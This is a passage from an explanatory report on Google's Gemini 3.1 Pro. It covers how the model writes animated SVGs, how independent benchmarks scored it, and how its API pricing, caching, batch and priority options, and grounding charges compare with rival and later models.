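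4. The fourth makes the circle move. It changes cx, the horizontal position of the centre, from 20 to 180 and back again over four seconds, and repeats this forever.
5. The fifth closes the circle. The animation is inside the circle's code, so it affects only the circle.
6. The last line closes the picture.

The browser calculates the ball's position at each moment, because the file contains no frames. After one second, for example, the ball's centre is at 100, halfway across.

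The picture stays sharp at any size for the same reason. A video stores a fixed number of coloured dots, so enlarging it makes the dots bigger. With an SVG, the browser recalculates the edge of the circle for each screen, so the ball is as crisp on a wall display as on a phone.

The file is about 270 bytes long. A four-second video at one megabit per second, a modest rate chosen for illustration, would take 500,000 bytes, roughly 1,850 times as much. A video of such a plain scene could be compressed further, and an SVG with thousands of shapes would be much larger, so the saving depends on the picture being fairly simple. SVG is also easy to edit. Changing "red" to "blue" recolours the ball, and *VAnim* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of editing as the format's most important advantage for designers.

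SVG is a poor format for photographic detail. A photograph of a forest has fine texture almost everywhere, so an SVG of it would need a separate shape for nearly every patch of colour. The file would be enormous and would probably still look like an illustration. A designer can embed a photograph in an SVG, but the photograph will still blur when enlarged. Some websites also do not accept SVG files. Willison (2026), in *56 posts tagged “svg”*, describes a tool he built to convert animated SVGs to video so he can share them on those sites.

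Models animate by describing changes, as the fourth line of the example does, because writing out every frame takes too many tokens. Liang and colleagues found that 24 frames, or one second of film, took 86,000 tokens on average, which exceeds 3.1 Pro's output limit. Most of the changes models choose simply slide, turn or resize a shape. A waving flag is harder to write because its outline bends, so the code must give new coordinates for the curve over time. Liang and colleagues observed that general-purpose models, including Gemini 3 Pro, mostly avoided this kind of movement.

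One way around the problem is to take the movement from a video. *LiveSVG* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort a drawing's shapes into meaningful groups and filter candidate videos, but a separate video model supplied the motion.

Code can also be valid and still produce the wrong picture. In April 2026, Willison asked GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, for a pelican on a bicycle, and it added animation he hadn't requested. The wheels turned, but the pelican floated in the top left corner because the animation instruction had overridden the one that put it on the seat. The model had written the code without seeing the result, and it fixed the fault once Willison described it.

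### What Google demonstrated at launch

Google said that 3.1 Pro could generate animated SVGs "directly from a text prompt", ready to use on a website. The other three demonstrations were larger programs, each meant to show a different skill.

The first was a dashboard that displayed the orbit of the International Space Station. The model had to connect to a public stream of live data and present it in a readable form. Google presented this as a test of linking complicated technical systems to a usable design. It is the easiest of the three to check, because the position on the dashboard can be compared with the station's actual position.

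The second was a three-dimensional flock of starlings. Users could steer the birds through hand tracking, and the music changed with the flock's movement. Google suggested that designers and researchers could use the model to quickly prototype interfaces that combine sight, sound and gesture.

For the third, Google asked for a modern personal portfolio site based on Emily Brontë's novel *Wuthering Heights*. Google meant this to show that the model could turn the mood of a book into choices about layout and style. It said the site captured "the essence of the protagonist", which is a subjective judgment.

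Google chose these examples and did not say in the announcement how many attempts each one took or whether anyone had corrected the code afterwards. They therefore show what the model could do at its best, but not how often it would do it.

### Willison's pelican

For years, Willison has given new models the same prompt: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". The test is useful because bicycles have a precise structure, pelicans are awkwardly shaped for riding them, and anyone can judge the result at a glance.

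After thinking for 323.9 seconds, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew a white pelican in a baseball cap and a green scarf, riding a red bicycle along a road. Willison was pleased that the pelican's legs were clearly on either side of the frame, which models often get wrong, and he liked the fish in the basket.

The code in Willison's transcript shows that much of the drawing was arithmetic. The model described one wheel, with its tyre, rim, spokes and hub, and placed two copies of it 350 units apart. The bottom of each tyre is 523 units down, and the line at the edge of the road covers 517 to 523, so the bicycle stands on the road. The tube that rises from the pedals ends at (491, 310), within a tenth of a unit of the line of the front fork. Google's summary of the model's reasoning also records several changes to the order of the leg, foot and pedal. The order matters because SVG paints each new shape over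 the earlier ones.

Willison then tried a harder prompt, asking for a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage, clearly pedalling a bicycle with spokes and a correctly shaped frame. The model produced a brown bird with detailed feathers on a teal bicycle, and in the code it labelled the pouch and neck colours as breeding plumage.

His earlier results show how quickly the drawings had improved. In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, drew a simple grey bird on a bicycle of plain black lines. On 12 February 2026, he tested the updated Gemini 3 Deep Think and called its pelican "the best one I've seen so far". He did not say whether 3.1 Pro's was better. Since Deep Think ran on the same underlying model, the two results probably reflect the same advance.

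Willison's two launch-day pictures were still images, so they didn't test animation. Jeff Dean, who leads work on Gemini at Google, posted a video with an animated pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe driving a tiny car and several other animals. Willison praised the choice because he had been asking AI companies to show things their older models could not do.

The video also raises a doubt about the test, because a good pelican is not much evidence of general ability if a company trains its models to draw pelicans on bicycles. Willison had planned for this by promising to try other animals and vehicles, but Dean's video covered several of those as well. In *204 posts tagged “gemini”*, Willison (2026) wrote in October that Google was the only AI company whose staff he knew to have worked specifically on SVG. That work helps people who want SVGs, but it makes the pelican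 a weaker test of the models' other abilities.

By the autumn, the test was too easy to separate Google's best models. Willison described Gemini 4 Argon's pelicans as "all excellent" in October, and in November he wrote that Gemini's pelicans had been great for some time. He added a much harder request, for a 3D animation that used real map data to show a giant robot stomping around New York. The newer models also produced pelicans faster. At their high setting, Gemini 4 Argon took 2 minutes 29 seconds and Gemini 4 Neon took 1 minute 11 seconds, compared with almost five and a half minutes for 3.1 Pro, although Google's servers were under heavy load when he tested 3.1 Pro.

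### Independent tests

Gemini 3 Pro was already among the best models at SVG before the upgrade. *VectorGym*, a set of SVG tests from March 2026, scored it 69.92 for drawing from a text description and 88.71 for editing existing SVGs, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 69.19 and 88.07. Gemini did less well at animation. When Liang and colleagues gave it a drawing and a description of how the parts should move, 86.2% of its files worked, compared with 88.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 100% for their own specialised system.

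The closest independent test of what Google claimed for 3.1 Pro is *Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, April 2026). It tested how well models could recreate 300 professional SVG graphics from a description, an image, or both. It also tested 50 animations in Lottie, another text format for moving graphics. It scored each result by its similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. The table gives that score, followed in brackets by the share of files that could be displayed.

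| Task | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG from a description | 0.723 (98%) | 0.733 (100%) | 0.724 (97%) |
| SVG from an image | 0.695 (84%) | 0.918 (100%) | 0.744 (100%) |
| Lottie animation from a description | 0.362 (100%) | 0.242 (98%) | 0.324 (60%) |
| Lottie animation from a description and an image | 0.381 (66%) | 0.598 (96%) | 0.486 (82%) |

The Lottie rows show results for 3.1 Pro. For the SVG rows, Deganutti and colleagues used whichever Gemini 3.1 model did better, Pro or the smaller Flash-Lite, so 3.1 Pro may have done slightly worse on SVG than the table shows.

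Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the three models at making an animation from a description alone, the task Google had advertised, and every file it wrote was playable. But its similarity score of 0.362 is low, partly because a description leaves out details, so a model can follow it faithfully and still produce something unlike the original. Deganutti and colleagues also found missing parts and missing movement in the animations they examined, and classed the task as unsolved for all three models.

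Adding an image made the task easier for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but a third of 3.1 Pro's animations stopped working. Deganutti and colleagues found a similar problem with Gemini's static SVGs, where long files were often cut off. A designer who wanted to turn an existing picture into code therefore had good reason to choose GPT-5.4.

Tests of web pages and other code were less favourable. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that 3.1 Pro placed seventh for coding on Arena, a site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. *The Single-File Test* (2026), in which people rated complete web pages that models produced in one attempt, put the Gemini family in the middle, behind Claude. Gemini's pages tended to get lower ratings when the model had reasoned for longer. A five-minute wait is therefore no reason to expect a better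 page, although difficult requests may explain both the longer reasoning and the lower ratings.

By November 2026, many newer models had surpassed 3.1 Pro at coding animated web pages. For *AnimWeb-Bench*, Zhang and Li (2026) recorded the opening animations of 124 real websites and gave 14 models the recordings and each site's images and icons. Each model had one attempt to rebuild each page in code. Zhang and Li scored how closely the copy matched the original, both as a still page and in motion, with 1 being a perfect match.

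| Model | Layout of the still page | Position of moving parts | Speed and direction of moving parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.304 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.595 | 0.393 | 0.265 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.537 | 0.346 | 0.225 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.345 | 0.231 | 0.146 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.332 | 0.230 | 0.153 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came eleventh for the position of moving parts and twelfth for their speed and direction. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, beat it easily. 3.1 Pro scored low even though it received the full video, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 received only two still frames per second. Human judges broadly agreed with the scores. On a sample of 50 pages, they preferred Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max's version to 3.1 Pro's at least half the time, for both appearance and movement.

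Copying a busy professional website is a different task from inventing a small animation, and Zhang and Li did not include any Gemini 4 model. Neither they nor Deganutti and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, so Google's claim that animation improved over that model rests on Google's own examples.

The models in the main AnimWeb-Bench comparison also could not watch their pages run. When Zhang and Li gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a tool for recording its page and comparing it with the original, Codex's animation scores rose by 4% to 7%. Developers who used 3.1 Pro in Antigravity could use Antigravity's browser testing to check for mistakes in a similar way.

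## How is the price of a request worked out?

Google charges for Gemini 3.1 Pro by the token, with one rate for input (everything the user sends) and a higher rate for output (everything the model writes). In May 2026, Google listed the rates below for Standard, the Gemini API's default option.

| Length of the prompt | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200,000 tokens | $2 | $12 |
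| More than 200,000 tokens | $4 | $18 |

To price a request, a developer multiplies the input tokens by the input rate and the output tokens by the output rate, then adds the two results. Take a request with 10,000 input tokens, or about 7,500 words, and 2,000 output tokens:

- Input: 10,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.020
- Output: 2,000 × $12 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.024
- Total: $0.044

A thousand such requests cost $44. The output costs more than the input here, although it has only a fifth as many tokens.

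The input rate is the same for text, images, audio and video. An hour of recorded speech costs 23 cents to send, and an image at the default resolution costs about a fifth of a cent.

### No free tier on the Gemini API

Google offered no free use of 3.1 Pro through the Gemini API, although it gave free tokens for several other models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. New Google Cloud customers get a $300 welcome credit, but from March 2026 they could not spend it on the Gemini API. Customers who already had the credit could spend the rest until it expired.

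A developer therefore had to pay even for a first test, though the $5 minimum payment for prepaid accounts covered 113 requests of the size above. Paying also gave developers some privacy, because Google uses free users' prompts and answers to improve its products, but not those of paying users.

### The jump at 200,000 tokens

If the input is longer than 200,000 tokens, the higher rates apply to the whole request, not just to the tokens beyond the first 200,000. Google's price page for Vertex AI, *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, states that in this case "all tokens (input and output) are charged at long context rates".

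The Gemini API's price page doesn't state this rule, but it sets the output rate by the length of the prompt, which is consistent with it. Only the input counts towards the threshold, so a long answer cannot push a request over it.

The table shows what happens to a request with 5,000 output tokens as its input grows.

| Input tokens | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199,000 | $0.398 | $0.060 | $0.458 |
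| 201,000 | $0.804 | $0.090 | $0.894 |
| 300,000 | $1.200 | $0.090 | $1.290 |

The request in the second row is 2,000 tokens longer than the one in the first, or about three pages of text, and costs almost twice as much. If Google applied the higher rates only to the excess input, the second request would cost about 46 cents instead of 89.

Trimming a prompt that is slightly over the threshold is therefore worthwhile. Developers can count a prompt's tokens before sending it, and Google doesn't charge for the count or deduct it from their quota. The 200,000-token threshold is roughly equal to 150,000 words, 178 images at the default resolution, or an hour and 44 minutes of audio, each of which would leave almost no room for the question.

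Splitting a long document can also save money. Two requests, each with 150,000 input tokens and 2,500 output tokens, cost $0.66 in total, about half the price of the 300,000-token request in the table. Splitting works well for summarising separate chapters but badly for finding contradictions, because the model cannot compare passages from different halves.

Agents and long chats can cross the threshold gradually, since the program usually resends the earlier conversation with each new step. Suppose a coding agent's input grows by 10,000 tokens per step (an invented figure). The first 20 steps each stay within 200,000 tokens and send 2.1 million in total, which costs $4.20 without caching. The next 20 steps send 6.1 million tokens at the higher rate, which costs $24.40. A developer can avoid most of that $24.40 by having the agent summarise its work and start a new conversation before it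 reaches the threshold.

The most expensive single request under the Standard option costs $5.37. It uses the model's maximum of 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens.

### How thinking tokens change the bill

Google counts thinking tokens as output, so most of the bill can be for text the user never sees. Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 output tokens in the $0.044 request are the visible answer and the other 1,500 are thinking tokens. In the next table, the prompt and the 500-token answer stay the same, and only the number of thinking tokens changes.

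| Thinking tokens | Total output tokens | Cost of the request | Share of the cost due to thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2,000 | $0.044 | 41% |
| 9,500 | 10,000 | $0.140 | 81% |
| 19,500 | 20,000 | $0.260 | 90% |

The price rises almost sixfold from the first row to the last, although the answer is the same length. Thinking also costs 50% more in a request above the threshold, where the output rate is $18.

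Developers know the input cost in advance, but they can only estimate the output cost, because the length of the model's thinking isn't fixed beforehand. Google reports the number of thinking tokens with each response, so the most reliable way to estimate a bill is to run a sample of real prompts and look at those counts. Choosing the low or medium thinking level should reduce the cost, but developers then have to check that the answers are still good enough.

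### Context caching

Context caching is useful for programs that repeatedly send the same long text. For example, a support chatbot may need to include a product manual with every customer's question.

For 3.1 Pro, cached tokens cost $0.20 per million in prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $0.40 per million in longer ones, a tenth of the normal input rate in each case. Cached text still takes up space in the context window because the model treats it as the beginning of the prompt, so a large cache can help push a request over the 200,000-token threshold.

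Google's *Context caching* describes two kinds of caching. Explicit caching guarantees the discount, but the developer has to create the cache, and Google charges $4.50 per million tokens for each hour of storage. Google deletes the cache after an hour unless the developer sets a different time. Implicit caching is automatic and has no storage charge, but Google does not guarantee the discount. According to Google, caching with 3.1 Pro requires at least 4,096 tokens, so a short set of instructions does not qualify.

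On Vertex AI, Google also charges the normal input rate for the tokens used to create an explicit cache. Customers pay this on top of the storage charge, according to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini explicit context cache creation billing*.

Suppose a law firm asks 20 questions in an hour about a contract of 150,000 tokens. Without caching, it sends the contract 20 times at $0.30 each, which comes to $6.00. With an explicit cache, it pays:

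- $0.30 to create the cache (150,000 tokens at $2 per million)
- $0.60 to use it 20 times (150,000 tokens at $0.20 per million, or $0.03 each time)
- $0.675 to store it for an hour (150,000 tokens at $4.50 per million)

The total is about $1.58, a saving of 74%. This excludes the questions and answers, which cost the same with or without caching. Google's list of caching charges for the Gemini API has no separate entry for creating a cache. If that step is free on the Gemini API, the total would be about $1.28.

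#### How many uses make caching worthwhile?

Storage costs the same however often the program uses the cache, so caching pays only if there are enough uses to cover it. The number needed follows from the rates. For every million tokens of text, used *n* times over *h* hours:

- Without caching, the cost is 2*n* dollars.
- With caching, the cost is 2 dollars to create the cache, 0.20*n* to use it and 4.50*h* to store it.

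Caching is cheaper when 2 + 0.20*n* + 4.50*h* is less than 2*n*, which simplifies to *n* > 1.11 + 2.5*h*. The length of the text cancels out, so the result is the same for a 10,000-token manual and a 150,000-token contract. For prompts above the threshold, the normal rate is $4 and the cached rate is $0.40, which gives *n* > 1.11 + 1.25*h*.

| Time in storage | Uses needed, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | Uses needed, longer prompts |
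|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 3 |
| 8 hours | 22 | 12 |
| 24 hours | 62 | 32 |

Over a working day, an explicit cache for a prompt below the threshold pays for itself if the program uses it about three times an hour. If people consult a document only occasionally, it is cheaper to send it again with each request.

A forgotten cache can become expensive because Google sets no maximum storage time. The contract above would cost $16.20 a day to store, or $486 over 30 days, even if nobody asked a question about it. Developers can limit the cost by keeping the default storage time of one hour and extending it only when they need to.

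Implicit caching would be the cheapest choice for the law firm if it worked every time. The first question would cost $0.30 and the other 19 would cost $0.03 each, for a total of $0.87. But it would have to work for at least 17 of those 19 questions to cost less than the explicit cache. To make a match more likely, Google advises developers to put the shared text at the start of the prompt and send similar requests close together.

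On Vertex AI, Google keeps implicit caches for 3.1 Pro only in memory and removes them when it needs the space. For Gemini 4 Argon and a few other newer models, it moves them to longer-lasting storage so later requests can use them. Users of 3.1 Pro therefore have more reason to create an explicit cache if their requests are far apart.

### Batch, Flex and Priority

Developers can pay less for requests that can wait, or more for urgent ones. Batch was available for 3.1 Pro from the start, and Google introduced Flex and Priority on 1 April 2026. The prices in this table are per million tokens. The first price in each pair is for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and the second is for longer ones.

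| Option | Input | Output | Cached input | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2 / $4 | $12 / $18 | $0.20 / $0.40 | Seconds to minutes |
| Batch | $1 / $2 | $6 / $9 | $0.20 / $0.40 | Up to 24 hours |
| Flex | $1 / $2 | $6 / $9 | $0.20 / $0.40 | 1 to 15 minutes |
| Priority | $3.60 / $7.20 | $21.60 / $32.40 | $0.36 / $0.72 | Seconds |

Ten thousand requests of the ordinary size above would cost $440 with Standard, $220 with Batch or Flex, and $792 with Priority. Storing a cache for Priority requests costs $8.10 per million tokens per hour instead of $4.50.

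#### Batch

With Batch, a developer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Google's *Batch API* gives a target turnaround of 24 hours but says most jobs finish much sooner. This suits large jobs with no urgent deadline, such as sorting a year's customer emails by subject. If a developer resubmits a job that seems to have failed, Google creates a second job, and the developer could pay for both.

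Batch does not reduce the price of cached tokens, so caching can make a batch more expensive. If the law firm sent its 20 questions as a batch without caching, the contract would cost $3.00. With an explicit cache, the firm would pay $0.90 to create and use the cache, plus $0.675 for every hour until the batch finished. Caching would save money only if the batch finished in less than about three hours. If the batch took the full 24 hours, the contract would cost $17.10.

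For some models on Vertex AI, Google combines the Batch and caching discounts, which takes 95% off the normal input rate. Its price page listed no combined rate for 3.1 Pro, so the combined discount may not be available for that model.

#### Flex

Flex costs the same as Batch, but the program sends each request separately and waits for the answer. That makes Flex more useful for agents, whose next step often depends on the result of the last one. If an agent needed ten steps and each took as long as Google's target allows, the job would take ten days with Batch and two and a half hours with Flex.

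The main disadvantage is reliability, because Google runs Flex requests on spare capacity and may drop them when other traffic rises. According to Google's *Flex inference*, a dropped request returns an error and does not move to Standard automatically, so the developer never pays the full price unexpectedly. The developer has to write code that retries the request, and Google recommends waiting at least ten minutes before giving up.

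Google's sample code tries Flex up to three times, waiting longer between attempts, and sends the request through Standard if they all fail. This preserves most of the saving. If, hypothetically, one request in five ended up on Standard, the ordinary request would cost an average of 2.64 cents, 40% below the Standard price.

#### Priority

Priority requests cost 80% more than Standard ones for 3.1 Pro, and Google serves them first. *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* (Loher and Harrirou, 2026) recommended Priority for work such as live customer support. Only accounts in the two higher usage tiers could use it then, while any paying developer could use Flex.

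Even those accounts could send only part of their traffic this way. Google's *Priority inference* sets the default limit at 0.3 times the Standard rate limit, so a developer allowed 1,000 Standard requests a minute could send 300 as Priority. When a developer exceeds the limit, Google runs the extra requests as Standard and charges the Standard price. Each response shows which option Google used, which is worth checking because an app that seems to be on Priority may be getting Standard service much of the time.

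The extra 3.5 cents on an ordinary request may be worth paying when a customer is waiting for a reply. But Priority only moves a request forward in the queue and does not shorten the model's thinking, so a hard question can still take a long time.

### Search and maps grounding

Google charges for grounding with Search or Maps separately from tokens. Each service has a free monthly allowance of 5,000 per customer, shared across Gemini 3 and newer models. After that, Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches. Billing for search grounding with Gemini 3 models began on 5 January 2026, so this charge applied to 3.1 Pro from launch.

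One prompt can lead to several searches, and Google charges for each. Three searches cost $0.042, which nearly doubles the price of the ordinary $0.044 request. On Vertex AI, Google does not bill the material a search returns as input tokens.

Google described the free allowance inconsistently. In May, it gave Gemini API users 5,000 free "prompts" a month. By 11 October, Google had changed this to 5,000 free "search requests", and in late November the allowance on Vertex AI was 5,000 individual queries. It is safer to assume that every search counts. An app that sent 4,000 prompts a month, with three searches each, would pay nothing if Google counted prompts. If Google counted searches, the app would use 12,000 and pay $98 for the 7,000 above the allowance.

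Companies on Vertex AI can also ground answers in their own data, for $2.50 per 1,000 prompts.

### Vertex AI and failed requests

Google charged the same token rates for 3.1 Pro on Vertex AI as on the Gemini API, including for Batch, Flex, Priority and cache storage. From July 2026, Google added 10% to the price of generally available Gemini 3 models on regional endpoints, but this did not affect 3.1 Pro, which was available only on the global endpoint.

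Companies that used the model through AlphaEvolve, Google's agent for finding better algorithms, paid three times the normal price. The model cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, and the agent added $4 and $24, for a total of $6 and $36.

Vertex AI customers pay only for requests that return code 200, which means the request succeeded. If Google's servers are overloaded and return an error, the customer pays for neither input nor output. The Gemini API also doesn't charge for requests that fail with a 400 or 500 error, but these requests still count towards the developer's quota, so a program that keeps retrying during an outage could use up its quota without getting any answers.

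These rules cover only technical failures. If the model returns a wrong figure or code that does not run, the request is still billed as successful. A developer who needs three attempts to get working code pays for all three, so a fair estimate of a task's cost has to include the failed attempts.

### Has the price changed since launch?

Google had not changed the token rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro by 30 November 2026, more than nine months after the launch. Its Vertex AI price page listed $2 and $12 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 and $18 for longer ones, on both 24 August and 30 November.

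The Gemini API's rates were also the same at the latest available check, on 11 October. Google's release notes list no price change for the model up to 13 October. A later change on the Gemini API alone is possible but unlikely, because the two services had charged the same token rates until then.

In April, Flex gave developers a way to pay half price without using Batch. Google also offered temporary half-price deals on several newer models in the autumn, but not on 3.1 Pro.

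## Was Gemini 3.1 Pro cheap for what it did?

Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheap for a leading model when it came out. It cost the same per token as Gemini 3 Pro and less than half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Willison considered its benchmark scores very similar to those of Opus 4.6. Google then kept the price the same while it released newer models, several of them cheaper and better. By December 2026, 3.1 Pro was still the cheapest sensible choice for only a few jobs.

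### The price of one request at launch

The rates for the two rivals below come from Aigazine's *Gemini 3.1 Pro tops Intelligence Index at 56M tokens*. The last column shows the cost of the previous section's ordinary request, which has 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens.

| Model, February 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
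| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 | $0.044 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | $1.75 | $14 | $0.0455 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $5 | $25 | $0.100 |

By this measure, GPT-5.2 cost almost the same as 3.1 Pro. It was slightly cheaper when the input was more than eight times as long as the output, as with a question about a book, and slightly more expensive otherwise.

The table's comparison holds only if every model uses the same number of tokens for the same job, which is rarely true. The biggest difference is in how long models think. If one model charges half as much for output as another but writes three times as many thinking tokens, its output costs 50% more. Companies also split text into tokens differently, and can change their method between versions. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Willison estimated that Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.46 times as much as Opus 4.6 once he accounted for such a change.

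### What whole tasks cost

A better comparison gives each model the same work and adds up the bill. Artificial Analysis, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), did this at launch. The company tests AI models and combines the results into a score called the Intelligence Index, which at the time covered ten tests, including science questions, programming and research-level physics. It ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at their highest thinking settings. *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives the scores and costs:

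| Model | Index score | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | $892 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | $2,486 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | $2,304 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | $547 |

GPT-5.2 cost only 3% more than 3.1 Pro for the ordinary request but 2.6 times as much for the whole index, mainly because 3.1 Pro produced relatively little output. It used about 57 million output tokens. Aigazine gives a similar figure for 3.1 Pro and 130 million for rival models. At $12 per million, the 57 million tokens cost $684, about three quarters of 3.1 Pro's bill.

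GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, cost 39% less than 3.1 Pro and scored seven points lower on the index. But it did better on GDPval-AA, the part of the index that tests agents on real-world work, as did GPT-5.2 and two Claude models. For a company that wanted an agent for office work, GLM-5 was a cheaper and probably better option from the start.

The upgrade from Gemini 3 Pro raised the cost of running the index by $72, or about 9%, although the token rates had not changed. Some users thought the increase was much larger. One complained in *Where did Gemini 3 Pro go?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that 3.1 "thinks a lot and I'm running out of credits". Both the 9% figure and the complaint could be right, since the cost of particular coding jobs could have risen much more than the average across the ten tests.

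The ARC Prize Foundation also publishes costs per task for its logic puzzles. According to results quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, 3.1 Pro solved 98% of the older ARC-AGI-1 set at 52 cents per puzzle and 77% of ARC-AGI-2 at 96 cents per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 scored in the mid-60s on ARC-AGI-2 and cost more.

Even 96 cents is a lot for one puzzle. It is about 22 times the price of the ordinary request and would pay for up to 80,000 output tokens. The answer is only a small grid of coloured squares, so nearly all of that money must have paid for thinking tokens.

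### Flash models: lower rates, but not always lower bills

Flash is Google's line of faster and usually cheaper models. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that Google had released four of them in 106 days. Google released no new Pro model in that time.

Gemini 3.5 Flash came out in May at $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, both a quarter less than 3.1 Pro's prices. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that running the index on it cost $1,552, 75% more than on 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55, two points below 3.1 Pro's launch score.

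Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more to run than 3.1 Pro because of its input. Its 73 million output tokens cost $657, slightly less than 3.1 Pro's output. That leaves about $895 for input, compared with roughly $208 for 3.1 Pro. The agent tests caused most of the increase, because 3.5 Flash took more steps and each extra step adds input. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, concluded that the Flash name "no longer implies a clear cost advantage" for developers who run agents.

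In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index and began publishing an average cost per task, which is the total cost divided by the number of tasks. For the later Flash models, this cost is only loosely related to the token rates. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), all at the high thinking level.

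| Model | Month of test | Input / output, per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | July | $1.50 / $9 | $0.59 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August | $0.75 / $3.75 (introductory) | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | $0.75 / $3.75 (introductory) | $0.58 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash's output tokens cost less than half as much as 3.5 Flash's, but a task cost almost the same. The model used 30% more output tokens per task than 3.7 Flash and took more steps. It also scored higher than the earlier models, so developers got better work for about the same money. Lowering the thinking level cut the cost of a task to 41 cents at medium and 24 cents at low, but the score fell from 59 to 57 at medium and 52 at low.

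The prices for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are introductory. Google will double them on 1 January 2027, which would raise the cost of a 3.8 Flash task to about $1.16 if the model uses the same number of tokens.

### Prices in December 2026

By December, Google also sold four Gemini 4 models: Argon, Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen. The introductory price for Argon and Carbon ended on 30 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's notices.

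The next table lists each model's rates and the cost of two requests. The ordinary request is the same as before. The long one has 300,000 input tokens, about a thousand pages, and 5,000 output tokens.

| Model | Type of price | Input / output, per million tokens | Ordinary request | Long request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Introductory, to 31 December | $0.75 / $3.75 | $0.015 | $0.24 |
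| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Standard, from 1 January 2027 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.030 | $0.49 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Standard | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.030 | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Standard | $1.50 / $9 | $0.033 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | $2 / $12, or $4 / $18 for long prompts | $0.044 | $1.29 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Standard | $3 / $15 | $0.060 | $0.98 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | Introductory, to 30 November | $2 / $10 | $0.040 | $0.65 |
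| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | Standard, from 1 December | $4 / $20 | $0.080 | $1.30 |

Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash cost the same as 3.8 Flash. On Vertex AI, Google gives the introductory discount as a credit for half of what the customer spends, so the first bill may look higher than expected.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one of these models that still had higher rates for long prompts. Google Cloud's price page of 30 November listed the same Flash rates above and below 200,000 input tokens, and a single set of rates for Gemini 4. This makes 3.1 Pro look much worse for long documents. It cost 27% less than Neon for the ordinary request, but for the long one it cost 32% more than Neon and only a cent less than Carbon.

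Caching doesn't help 3.1 Pro much compared with newer models, because Google takes 90% off its input rate for cached tokens and 95% off for Gemini 4. Reusing a cached document of 300,000 tokens costs 12 cents with 3.1 Pro, 6 cents with Carbon and 4.5 cents with Neon, before any storage charge. With 3.8 Flash it costs about 2 cents in December, and Google listed a storage rate of $0.50 per million tokens per hour, a ninth of the rate for 3.1 Pro.

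Carbon became available to all paying developers on 10 November. At its introductory rate, which lasted until the end of the month, it cost no more than 3.1 Pro per input token and less per output token. Bills could still be high because its long reasoning uses many output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) measured 123,000 output tokens per task, which would cost $1.23 even at the introductory rate.

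At standard prices, a Carbon task cost $7.76 in total and an Argon task $7.68. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had put Argon at $3.98, also at the standard price. Google had not changed the price in between, but Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder version of the index. Costs per task are therefore comparable only within one version, and the 58 cents for 3.8 Flash in September does not mean it was 13 times cheaper than Carbon.

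Neon cost $6.44 per task in November at its highest thinking level, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It used about 15% more tokens than Carbon, but its rates were 25% lower. At the next thinking level down, it matched Carbon's score for less than half the cost. The saving may be smaller on short tasks, because Copes (2026) found in *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* that Neon used many thinking tokens on them.

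### Can a Flash model replace a Pro model?

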